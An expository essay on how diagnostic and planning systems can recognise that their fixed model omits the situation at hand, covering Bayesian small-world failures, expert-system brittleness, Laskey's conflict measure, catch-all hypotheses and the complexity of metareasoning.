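# How reasoning systems can recognise that their own model does not fit the situation

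## How a system with a fixed model fails without noticing

Many computer programs that diagnose, predict or classify use a fixed model, which is a set of variables, rules and probabilities that stays the same while the program works on a case. A simple medical program might hold a list of diseases and, for each disease, the share of patients who show each symptom. A doctor enters the patient's findings, such as a cough or a temperature of 39 degrees, and the program returns a diagnosis. If the patient's disease is not on the list, the program will usually return a diagnosis anyway, in the same form as a correct one and often with the same stated confidence. Research on detecting this kind of mismatch runs from the expert systems of the 1970s to today's language models, and the problem has been difficult throughout because the program has to detect the mismatch with the model it already has.

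The statistician Leonard Savage called the restricted set of possibilities in a model a small world. In an example from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth into the same bowl. In this small world, the sixth egg is either good or rotten. The larger world it simplifies also includes eggs that smell fresh but carry salmonella, and no cook could list everything in it.

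*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013; first presented in 1991) applies Savage's term "small world" to automated reasoning. A model can leave out part of the larger world in two ways. It may omit a possible value of a variable, such as a third disease when the model lists only two, or it may omit a whole variable. Laskey's example is a threat-assessment system deceived by electronic interference that puts "ghost targets" on the radar screen. The system fails because its knowledge base, the store of facts and probabilities it reasons from, contains nothing about the interfering device.

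The people who supply a program's probabilities take many things for granted. Laskey writes $q$ for all of these assumptions, so a number the program stores as $P(x)$ is really $P(x \mid q)$, the probability of $x$ if $q$ holds. Because $q$ appears nowhere in the program, the program cannot treat any finding as evidence against it.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Probabilistic programs revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The rule takes the probability that a disease had before the findings (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of those findings among patients with the disease, and divides by the overall probability of the findings:

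$$P(A \mid \text{findings}) = \frac{P(A)\,P(\text{findings} \mid A)}{P(\text{findings})}$$

Suppose a model contains two diseases, A and B, which are equally common among a clinic's patients. Coughing occurs in 80 percent of patients with A and 20 percent of patients with B. For a coughing patient, the top of the fraction in Bayes' rule is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. The bottom is the sum of the two, 0.5, so the posterior probability of A is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 percent.

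A model with many variables needs an economical way to store its probabilities. In a Bayesian network each variable is a node in a graph, arrows run between variables that bear directly on each other, and each node carries a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Put the disease at the top, with arrows to six symptoms that are each present or absent. A table of every combination would have 128 entries. The network gets by with 13 numbers, one for the disease and two for each symptom, and multiplying the right ones together gives the probability of any combination. (The saving rests on an assumption, namely that the symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is settled.)

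Two patients come to the clinic. The first has a cough, a headache and a fever, which are typical of A. The second has a rash, joint pain and swollen glands, which are typical of neither disease. The model gives these three symptoms probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.04 under A, and 0.02 each under B.

| Findings | Probability under A | Probability under B | Overall probability | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
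| Cough, headache, fever | 0.36 | 0.0072 | 0.1836 | 98% |
| Rash, joint pain, swollen glands | 0.0004 | 0.000008 | 0.000204 | 98% |

Both patients get the same diagnosis with the same 98 percent probability. The second patient's findings are 900 times less probable than the first's, but that difference affects only the overall probability of the findings, which Bayes' rule divides out. The ratio between A and B is 50 to 1 for both patients. A explains the second patient's findings badly, but B explains them fifty times worse. Since the probabilities of the two diseases must add up to 100 percent, A's is close to 100.

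Suppose the second patient actually has C, a disease that produces this combination in half of the people who have it. A model that gave C a prior of only 1 percent would put C at 96 percent and A below 4. The two-disease model effectively gives C a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise. More evidence may make the model more confident in the wrong disease. If the doctor adds a fourth symptom that also fits both diseases poorly, with a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B, A rises from 98 to 99 percent. Working out how much the findings should lower trust in the model as a whole takes a separate calculation, with numbers that the model does not contain.

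F. T. de Dombal and colleagues wrote a working program with this structure for acute abdominal pain, which applied Bayes' rule to a set of seven diseases. According to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on that work, they chose the complaint deliberately, partly because it has few possible diagnoses, as the low share of "unclassifiable" patients showed. Such a choice keeps failures infrequent but doesn't help the program recognise the ones that occur.

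Systems that don't use probabilities can fail in the same way. INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine from the University of Pittsburgh, gave each disease points for the findings it explained and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that the program settled on the leading disease once its score was 90 points above the nearest competitor's, or at once if it had no competitor. A disease that fit badly would get a low score, but the program compared that score only with the scores of other diseases on its list, so it could still settle on that disease.

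The program's list of diseases covered an estimated 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. From 42 published cases, Miller and colleagues evaluated it on the 19 in which every major diagnosis was on the list, because they thought a case with a missing disease would not be a fair test. The diseases they excluded were neither rarer nor more complex than the ones they kept. Selecting cases this way is sensible for measuring diagnostic skill, but no hospital could have screened out in advance cases like the 23 they removed. The program got 25 of 43 diagnoses right, counting tentative ones, against 28 for the hospital's clinicians. That result holds only for patients whose major diagnoses are all on the list.

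### Brittleness in expert systems

INTERNIST-1 was an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. By the 1980s researchers described the way such programs failed as brittle. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) explained that brittle systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

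MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reports that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN's recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own specialists. But in an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death.

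MYCIN had one crude check on its scope. It returned "unrecognized response" when given the name of a newly discovered bacterium. This checked only vocabulary, and the cholera entry passed. The cholera example shows what the program would do rather than harm it caused, since its builders never put it to use on hospital wards. McCarthy also allowed that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

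The best-known story of brittleness is weaker evidence, because it may be apocryphal. In it, an expert system infers from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant, because its builders never gave it the fact that only women become pregnant. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, call this "pregnant male syndrome" the classic example, but add "(apocryphal?)". A similar failure is documented in a footnote in *Major Lessons from This Work*. As a trick, McCarthy entered amniotic fluid (the fluid around a foetus) as the source of a male patient's culture, and MYCIN accepted it. This case is more telling because MYCIN's rules did include the fact that male patients are not pregnant. The builders had added that rule to keep the program from asking pointless questions, and evidently nothing connected it to the source of a culture.

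### Supplying the knowledge or detecting the gap

Users might compensate for these failures, but they could seldom learn an expert system's limits from the system itself. In *Expert Systems*, a survey of the technology for use on a space station, Buchanan counted the user's common sense as an attraction of programs that consult with a person. He also granted that nobody can prove a knowledge base complete, and that people whose lives depend on one need to know its scope and limits. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that knowledge was explicit in typical expert systems, but the limits of that knowledge often were not.

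Builders could improve the program itself by supplying the missing knowledge or by making it detect that something was missing. CYC was a major attempt to supply the knowledge. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, aiming to write down enough everyday knowledge that specialised systems built on it could fall back on common sense. It was meant to prevent errors like the pregnant male. CYC outlasted the expert-system boom. In 1994 it moved to a company, Cycorp, which kept enlarging it and sold applications based on it. By Lenat's death in 2023, it held tens of millions of statements. It never became the common foundation for other systems that Lenat had planned, and the language models that now answer everyday questions acquired their general knowledge from text.

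Even a complete CYC would not have solved the whole problem. Compton and colleagues point out that systems are also brittle within their own speciality, where common sense does not help. Laboratory values can combine in so many ways that no one will ask an expert about all of them, and experts' answers become speculative when the questions go beyond their experience.

*Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (Denning, 1988) argues that designers cannot write procedures for what they do not know that they do not know. A diagnostic system built before anyone understood the immune system would have had a blind spot for every immune disease. Medical researchers could come to recognise this gap, but in Denning's view the computer could not.

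Denning's argument against supplying the knowledge in advance seems right, but it is weaker against detection than Denning claims, because detecting a poor fit requires less knowledge than explaining it. In the two-disease example, the program computed the figure 0.000204 without any knowledge of disease C, then divided it out. Laskey similarly argues that a system that cannot revise its own model can still alert the user that the model may be inadequate. Compton and colleagues built such warnings into a system of ripple-down rules, a method of adding rules as errors come to light. Statisticians call testing a model against the world "model checking", a term that in software refers to formal verification.

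### Three explanations for a strange case

The low figure alone does not show whether anything has gone wrong, or what. The patient with the rash may have disease C, in which case the patient is out of scope because the case breaks an assumption built into the model. But the patient may also have A. By the model's own numbers, four in every 10,000 patients with A have exactly this combination of symptoms. The case would then be rare but correctly covered by the model, and the 98 percent would be sound. Or someone at the clinic may have entered another patient's symptoms, so that the data are faulty.

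All three cases produce the same findings and the same arithmetic, but they call for different actions. Repeating the examination exposes the typing error but does not help a patient with C, who needs a different model or a different doctor. In the rare case, the diagnosis should stand, and a warning would be a false alarm.

Whether a case counts as faulty data or as out of scope depends partly on what the builders put in the system. Laskey's ghost targets are out of scope for a system whose knowledge base omits interference. If the builders had included a variable for interference, the same screen would be a rare case within the system's scope.

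A group of staff at Digital Equipment Corporation, which used an expert system called R1 to configure computer orders, sorted reported problems by cause. Bobrow and colleagues list five causes: wrong component descriptions, wrong configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, errors in the input, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. Each of the first four had a named person responsible for it. But these people could see the failed configuration, while a program in the middle of a case has only the findings.

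MYCIN's builders relied on redundancy to handle bad data. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so one false reading should do little damage when the other evidence contradicts it. Redundancy helps less when the patient's disease is missing from the system's list, because the readings may all be correct and agree with one another yet match nothing on the list. *Major Lessons from This Work* saw no hope at the time of smoothly correcting a conceptual scheme that did not suit the problem. It admitted that the builders were always tempted to add more parameters and rules before changing the framework, and so expected to be slow to discover corrections for its fundamental limitations.

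## The exact way to decide whether to revise a model, and why it is seldom feasible

Laskey's *Conflict and Surprise* uses probability theory to derive an exact formula for how far a strange case should lower trust in a model. A program can seldom evaluate this formula, because one of its terms comes from a model that nobody has built.

### How findings change the odds against a model

Recall that $q$ stands for everything the builders took for granted. In any given case $q$ either holds or fails. Call the probability that it fails $\varepsilon$, and suppose that it is small, since builders who expected their assumptions to fail often would have chosen different ones. Laskey writes $P^a$ for the probabilities the program stores, which apply if $q$ holds, and $P^o$ for the probabilities that would apply if $q$ failed. In the larger world, the probability of any combination of values $x$ is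 a weighted average of the two:

$$P(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(x) + \varepsilon\,P^o(x)$$

Before the program has any findings, the fixed model approximates this mixture well. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, each of the fixed model's probabilities is within one percentage point of the mixture's.

Findings can remove that protection. In Bayes' rule for a disease $t$ and findings $e$, the top of the fraction (the probability of both together) and the bottom are now both mixtures:

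$$P(t \mid e) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(t,e) + \varepsilon\,P^o(t,e)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(e) + \varepsilon\,P^o(e)}$$

Each joint probability on top equals a posterior times the probability of the findings, so that $P^a(t,e) = P^a(t \mid e)\,P^a(e)$, and likewise for $P^o$. Substituting and regrouping gives

$$P(t \mid e) = (1-\varepsilon^*)\,P^a(t \mid e) + \varepsilon^*\,P^o(t \mid e), \qquad \varepsilon^* = \frac{\varepsilon\,P^o(e)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(e) + \varepsilon\,P^o(e)}$$

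The correct answer is still a weighted average of what the two models would conclude, but the weight on the alternative has moved from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^*$. The change is easier to follow as odds:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \times \frac{P^o(e)}{P^a(e)}$$

The odds against the fixed model after the findings are the odds before them times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the findings under the alternative divided by their probability under the fixed model.

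Suppose the builders set $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, which makes the starting odds 1 to 99. The findings have a probability of 0.0001 under the fixed model and 0.02 under the alternative. The likelihood ratio is 200, so the odds become 200 to 99, and the weight on the alternative rises from 1 percent to about 67 percent. If the probability of disease A is 98 percent under the fixed model and 5 percent under the alternative, the correct figure is about 36 percent, but the program still reports 98 percent.

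The clinic patient with the rash was an instance of the same sum, with disease C as the only alternative.

### The missing term

The 67 percent depends heavily on the figure of 0.02. If everything else in the example stays the same, other values give very different results:

| Probability of the findings under the alternative | Likelihood ratio | Weight on the alternative afterwards |
|---|---|---|
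| 0.02 | 200 | 67% |
| 0.002 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

In the bottom row the findings count in favour of the fixed model, even though it gave them only one chance in 10,000.

To fill in the missing term, someone has to work out which findings would be likely if the assumptions failed, which means building a model of those situations. But the builders chose the simpler model to avoid that work. As Laskey puts it, the system would need to have "already performed model revision" to decide whether to revise. Ordinary statistical tests don't avoid this problem, because they start from an alternative that someone has already formulated, and Laskey's alarm is meant to start the search for one.

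The value of $\varepsilon$ is also a guess. If the builders had set it at 0.1 percent, the 67 percent in the example would have been 17 percent. Laskey assumes that an expert who thought through the larger world would arrive at a distribution for it, and would trust that distribution more than the stored one. She does not claim that experts already have such a distribution in mind.

Laskey calls the exact calculation "clearly infeasible". That seems right for a system that has to watch for every possible failure of its assumptions, but only because the alternative is hard to build. The idea itself is consistent, and a hospital that already has a model of disease C can easily compute the ratio for C. More generally, $P^o$ is an average over all the ways $q$ could fail, such as a missing disease, a faulty instrument or a new strain of bacteria. A builder who can name some of these and give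 them sound probabilities can add up their contributions. The unnamed failures could only add to the total, so the result is a lower bound on $\varepsilon^*$. A high bound justifies an alarm, but a low one doesn't show that the model is safe. Laskey instead replaces the true alternative with a straw model, a rival simple enough to compute.

### What a better model would be worth

The value of $\varepsilon^*$ is not enough to decide whether a program should revise its model. If both models recommend the same drug, a revision does nothing for the current patient, but if the overlooked disease kills within hours, a weight of 5 percent may be enough to justify one. Laskey's 1990 paper *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (Laskey, 2013) describes the problem as dividing effort between using the current model and improving it. Because no model is exactly right, evidence against it will always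 turn up, and a system that pursued all of it would search for a better model forever and never act.

Poh and Horvitz worked out how to price the improvement. In work first presented in 1993, Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, considered someone who must choose among several actions and could first refine the model in some way $R$. The refined model will give each action $k$ an expected utility $\mu_k$, a number for how good its results are on average. Nobody knows these numbers before doing the work, but the decision-maker may be able to put a probability distribution over them. The expected value of refinement is then

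$$\text{EVR}(R) = E\big[\max_k \mu_k\big] - \max_k E\big[\mu_k\big]$$

The left-hand term is the average result of refining the model and then choosing the best action, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing now. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the same action would be best whatever the refined model turned out to be.

Poh and Horvitz sort refinements by what the modeller changes. Quantitative refinement improves the probabilities or the utilities. Conceptual refinement changes which outcomes or actions the model distinguishes, for example by splitting "rain" into drizzle and downpour. Structural refinement adds or removes variables that others depend on, such as wind speed as a predictor of rain. In the clinic, improving the estimate of how often disease A causes a rash would be quantitative refinement, and adding disease C to the list would be conceptual.

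Their running example is a host who must decide whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. An outdoor party is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, while an indoor party is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. The host's best estimate is a 40 percent chance of rain, which makes the outdoor party worth 0.60 and the indoor party 0.61, so without further thought the host would choose indoors. But the host is unsure of this estimate and thinks a more careful assessment could give any value from 30 to 50 percent with equal likelihood.

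Below a tipping point of about 39 percent, the outdoor party is the better choice. If the assessment comes out above that, the host stays indoors and the effort gains nothing. There is a 45 percent chance that it comes out below, in which case moving the party outdoors gains 0.05 on average. The refinement is therefore worth about 0.45 × 0.05, or 0.023. (Poh and Horvitz round the tipping point to 38 percent and get 0.022.)

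The host must subtract from this value the cost of making the assessment and any extra cost of solving a more complicated model, and should go ahead only if the result is positive. Planning several refinements is harder, because each one changes the value of the others, and finding the best sequence means searching through every possible one. Poh and Horvitz propose a greedy shortcut in which the modeller values each refinement as if it were the last, carries out the best one, and repeats until none is worth its cost. They concede that the assumption that no refinement will follow is usually false. The shortcut can stop too early when two refinements are worthwhile only together, so they suggest looking two steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile.

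To estimate the distributions over $\mu_k$, Poh and Horvitz suggested asking experienced analysts, who often have a sense of how much a given kind of refinement will help, or collecting statistics on the results of past refinements. They suspected that these distributions would be fairly stable in typical situations, but had not yet tested this in real decision analyses.

This requires less than Laskey's formula does. A clinic need not know what disease C looks like. It could record that ten of the last 200 strange cases it sent to a specialist came back with a different treatment, and how much better those ten patients did. But the record is a guide only to cases that resemble the earlier ones. The host could do the calculation because the chance of rain could be put between 30 and 50 percent. When a model omits something nobody has thought of, and there is no record of comparable cases,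 there is no distribution to average over, so the formula's value is undefined, not zero. A program that treats the missing value as zero will never revise its model. If it uses an invented distribution instead, the result is no more reliable than that distribution.

A system can sometimes set an upper limit on the value of a refinement without any new assessment. Poh and Horvitz report that no structural refinement can be worth more than perfect information about the variable it helps to predict. If the host knew the weather for certain, the party would be worth 0.868 on average instead of 0.61, so no additional predictor of the weather can be worth more than 0.258. This limit doesn't apply to conceptual refinement, which is the kind needed to add a missing disease.

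The approach becomes practical once the candidate revisions are stored. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) describes a planning system that keeps several possible repairs to its model and uses expected cost to choose its route, tests and backup plan.

### How hard it is to choose what to compute

Even if every probability and cost were available, the program would still have to choose which calculations or tests to carry out in the time it has. Researchers call this metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the question "how should I decide what to do?" rather than "what should I do?". The standard measure is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing.

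Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that three simple versions of this choice are computationally hard. One version involves dividing time among several tasks. In their example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save in each city. If it has five hours, the best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. If it has six, the best plan is to spend them all on the third city, for a saving of 4.

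Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, even when every savings curve is made of straight segments. No known method solves every instance in polynomial time, and none exists unless P equals NP. The problem becomes easy if each additional hour in a city saves less than the one before, but many real algorithms break that condition because they gain nothing during a setup phase.

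Choosing which options to investigate before picking one is also hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even if each option allows at most one test with two possible results and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

Their remaining problem is the closest to diagnosing a strange case, where the program has to find out whether it faces a rare case, a disease missing from its model or a typing error. In one example, a robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop a small object and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one check, it should find out whether it is indoors, because only that check can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping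 the object, which gives an expected utility of 5/12, against 1/3 for starting with either of the others. A greedy procedure that treats each check as the last would therefore start with the wrong one. The problem is NP-hard even when the true state determines the result of every check. In general it is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

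These proofs concern the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The proofs do not rule out methods that are usually fast, or that are fast and nearly optimal.

The 2015 paper *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, gives a seemingly more encouraging result for agents that must think while the world changes, such as a Mars rover making plans as a sandstorm approaches. They described the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, their costs, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. At every step the agent either thinks a little longer or takes the action its planning algorithm currently recommends. Lin and colleagues proved that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than running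 the planning algorithm to the end. In their proof, they run the algorithm until it stops, record every configuration it passes through, and pair each configuration with each state of the world. These pairs form the states of a larger Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. The agent in the 2015 paper has one deterministic planning algorithm and decides only whether to let it continue, so there are no more configurations to consider than there are steps in the run. Conitzer and Sandholm's programs have to divide a limited budget among competing uses, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

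The results also differ in what difficulty is measured against. Lin and colleagues compare the difficulty of the choice with the time it takes to solve a problem whose states are already listed one by one. Conitzer and Sandholm compare it with the length of a short description, such as a list of tests. Twenty tests, each positive, negative or not yet done, give about 3.5 billion combinations, so a method that is polynomial in the number of combinations can still take far too long for someone who starts from the list of tests.

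Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, and the construction in their proof may solve that problem completely before the agent can decide whether solving it is worthwhile. Laskey found the same circularity in model revision. The proof by Lin and colleagues also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planning algorithm will progress.

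### Ending the regress

Because metareasoning takes time, an agent that wants to be fully rational must also decide how much time to give it. That decision takes time too, which leads to what Lin and colleagues describe as an infinite regress of problems, each harder to compute than the last.

Model revision leads to a similar regress. Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, observed that managing small-world models can be viewed as a decision problem one level up. But a program needs a model to solve that problem, and the new model is also a small world that may leave out something important. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, asked what theory justifies the reasoning at the upper level. She proposed judging a search procedure that needs little computation by how closely its forecasts approach those of a larger-world model that the agent would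 prefer but cannot compute. She proved that, under certain conditions, the forecasts converge as the number of observations goes to infinity. She added that real forecasters "cannot wait until infinity", and left open how well such procedures perform in the short term.

In practice, designers end the regress with a rule that takes so little computation that there is no need to limit its use. Lin and colleagues did this with an approximation in which the agent always assumes that its next bout of thinking will be its last. More recent systems use a small trained controller instead. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) describes agents that learn the expected value of using computation along with the value of ordinary actions. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a controller for games such as Pac-Man and Tetris that carry on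 while the program plans. They avoid what they call the "paradox of planning-about-planning" because one pass through their controller takes orders of magnitude less computation than one step of the search it controls. The controller outperformed every fixed planning time they tried.

The most direct comparison with the 2015 method comes from Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*. They trained a controller on 10,000 planning problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one set of problems, a robot crosses a radioactive area and is still exposed while it stops to plan. In one example, the learned controller planned briefly at the start, moved on, and did most of its planning once it reached a spot with little radiation. The 2015 method could not look ahead to better places to plan. Its extra cost, relative to a robot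 that has the optimal plan without spending any time planning, was 2.4 times that of the learned controller.

A learned controller uses experience in place of the missing probabilities, much as Poh and Horvitz hoped to use statistics on past refinements. Its advice is therefore reliable only to the extent that its training problems resemble the one it faces, and Budd and colleagues say that their method needs a representative set of training problems. An out-of-scope case is by definition unlike the cases the program's builders planned for, so a learned controller may be least reliable when the program most needs to deliberate.

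*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) comes closer to the problem of detecting a poor fit. Its agent usually follows a fast, reflex-like policy, and a learned controller switches to slower planning when an uncertainty score suggests that the policy will do badly. This works because the planner can handle a wider range of situations than the policy. A program with a single fixed model has no comparable fallback.

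Language-model agents now make similar choices in words. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that reviews what a long run has established, proposes next steps, and weighs each against the remaining budget. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, a test of reconstructing programs, it reached 71.5 percent, against 63.7 percent for an agent with the same workers and budget that chose each step in a single call. The controller's own calls count against the budget, and when the budget is small, this overhead could outweigh the benefit. The model estimates the value of each step by qualitative judgement, which Dahal and colleagues distinguish from exact optimisation.

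Without such a controller, language models can be poor at allocating their reasoning. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams in which all the questions shared one budget of reasoning tokens, a setting close to the newspaper company's. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order printed and took almost no account of how many points each was worth. When the exams grew from five questions to 20, the share of questions that the five open-weight models seriously attempted fell from 80 to 40 percent. Prompting the models to plan ahead spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth more points. Computational hardness can't explain this, since a computer that knew how many tokens each question needed could find the best selection from 20 questions almost instantly. The models would have had to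 estimate those numbers themselves, and they showed little sign of trying. Five of the seven had 32 billion parameters or fewer and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better.

Most of this research assumes that the underlying model of the world is correct. Budd and colleagues also assume this, and call metareasoning under model uncertainty "largely an open problem". They cite one recent attempt by Godara and Alemán (2024). *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* describes an agent that repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how often each gives a reward. The number of situations the agent would have to consider grows exponentially with the number of options and rounds, so Godara and Alemán found only approximate solutions, and only for small tasks. They proved that, in these tasks, an optimal agent never stops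 to compute unless the computing changes its next choice. This agent still knows every option it has and every result an option can produce, and lacks only the probabilities.

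## Leaving room in the model for what it omits

The clinic's program gave the patient with the rash a 98 percent probability of disease A because its list contained only A and B. One remedy is to add an entry for "none of the above", which philosophers of science call a catch-all hypothesis. The probabilities can then add up to 100 percent without assuming that the list is complete. But the new entry still needs numbers, and philosophers and engineers had the same trouble finding them.

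### The catch-all hypothesis

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, credits the name to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who used it in 1970. Statisticians were already arguing about the idea. In a 1962 discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), George Barnard objected to Savage that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else", whose probability is usually very small, but he conceded that the probability of a particular finding given "something else" is likely to be vague. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know.

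A prior for the catch-all can come from experience. A clinic can count how many of its last thousand patients had an unlisted disease, without knowing which unlisted disease it will see next. The prior need not be small. More than half of the published cases that Miller and colleagues considered for INTERNIST-1 had a major diagnosis missing from the program's list. When the statistician Dennis Lindley wrote the catch-all's prior as $\varepsilon$, the usual symbol for a small quantity, Barnard replied that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that the prior could be anything up to 1.

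The probability of the findings under the catch-all, the term missing from Laskey's formula, is much harder to estimate. The clinic's records might show how often earlier patients with unlisted diseases had a rash, but a new disease need not resemble the old ones, and the clinic would need a figure for every combination of symptoms. Salmon calls this probability "utterly intractable" because the catch-all contains every hypothesis nobody has yet conceived, so working it out would require predicting the future of science.

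It does have an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Putting 1 in place of the missing term gives the highest weight that the catch-all could have after the findings:

$$\varepsilon^*_{\max} = \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(e) + \varepsilon}$$

If the clinic sets $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, this ceiling is about 5 percent for the patient with the cough, headache and fever, so the doctor can largely ignore unlisted diseases. For the patient with the rash it is 98 percent, and the true probability could be anywhere from zero to that. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (2008) makes a similar point about scholars who apply Bayes' rule to the history of science. A small prior doesn't justify leaving out a very implausible theory if none of the listed theories explains the evidence well, though these scholars often assume it does. However, a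 high ceiling is not a reliable sign that a patient has an unlisted disease. With a hundred findings, every combination is improbable, so the ceiling is close to 100 percent for almost every patient.

Lindley replied to Barnard that all probabilities are conditional. On this view the program's 98 percent is correct as long as everyone reads it as "98 percent if the disease is A or B". Barnard objected that figures conditional on different lists of alternatives are not comparable. Someone might consider one set of alternatives for one penny and a different set for another, and conclude that each penny has a one-third chance of being unbiased. Lindley said that a third still meant a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard answered that this made sense only if Lindley knew the condition was true. Barnard's objection is stronger for a doctor, who has to treat the patient whether or not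 the disease is A or B.

Salmon avoids the missing term by comparing theories in pairs. Dividing Bayes' rule for one theory by Bayes' rule for another cancels the bottom of the fraction, which is the only place where the catch-all appears:

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid e)}{P(T_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(T_1)\,P(e \mid T_1)}{P(T_2)\,P(e \mid T_2)}$$

Galileo's contemporaries could use the phases of Venus to compare Copernicus with Ptolemy without asking how probable those phases would be under a theory that nobody had invented. Such a comparison is a good way to choose between two theories, but it cannot show that both are wrong. In the clinic, the ratio between A and B was 50 to 1 for both patients.

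Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all is well defined for the person using it. "Everything else" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, some of which the person cannot describe. They accept that people can hold beliefs about vague propositions, so they do not rule out catch-alls, but they deny that rationality requires them.

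### When someone names the missing possibility

Suppose a specialist now tells the clinic about disease C, which then leaves the catch-all and needs its own prior. Shimony, in *Vindication*, defends what he calls the tempering condition, under which any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough that it could be accepted by the end of the investigation. The clinic also has to decide what happens to the probabilities of A and B.

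The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out and shares their probability among the rest in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism does the opposite, taking probability from the old possibilities in proportion and giving it to the new one. If $P$ stands for the probabilities before the discovery and $P^+$ for those after it, the ratio between any two old possibilities stays the same:

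$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about choice, mainly that learning of a new outcome does not change a person's preferences between two actions that differ only in the situations the person already knew about.

For the patient with the rash, the table shows what the rule gives for A and B once the doctor has settled on a probability for C.

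| Probability given to C | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 1.96% | 50 |
| 10% | 88.2% | 1.76% | 50 |
| 50% | 49.0% | 0.98% | 50 |
| 96.1% | 3.8% | 0.08% | 50 |

The bottom row matches the earlier calculation that gave C a prior of 1 percent. The rule is therefore correct here, but every other row satisfies it too, so the doctor cannot use it to choose between them. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new possibility, and reply that standard Bayesian theory does not predict priors either. That is a fair defence, but the doctor needs that probability to decide whether the diagnosis of A should stand.

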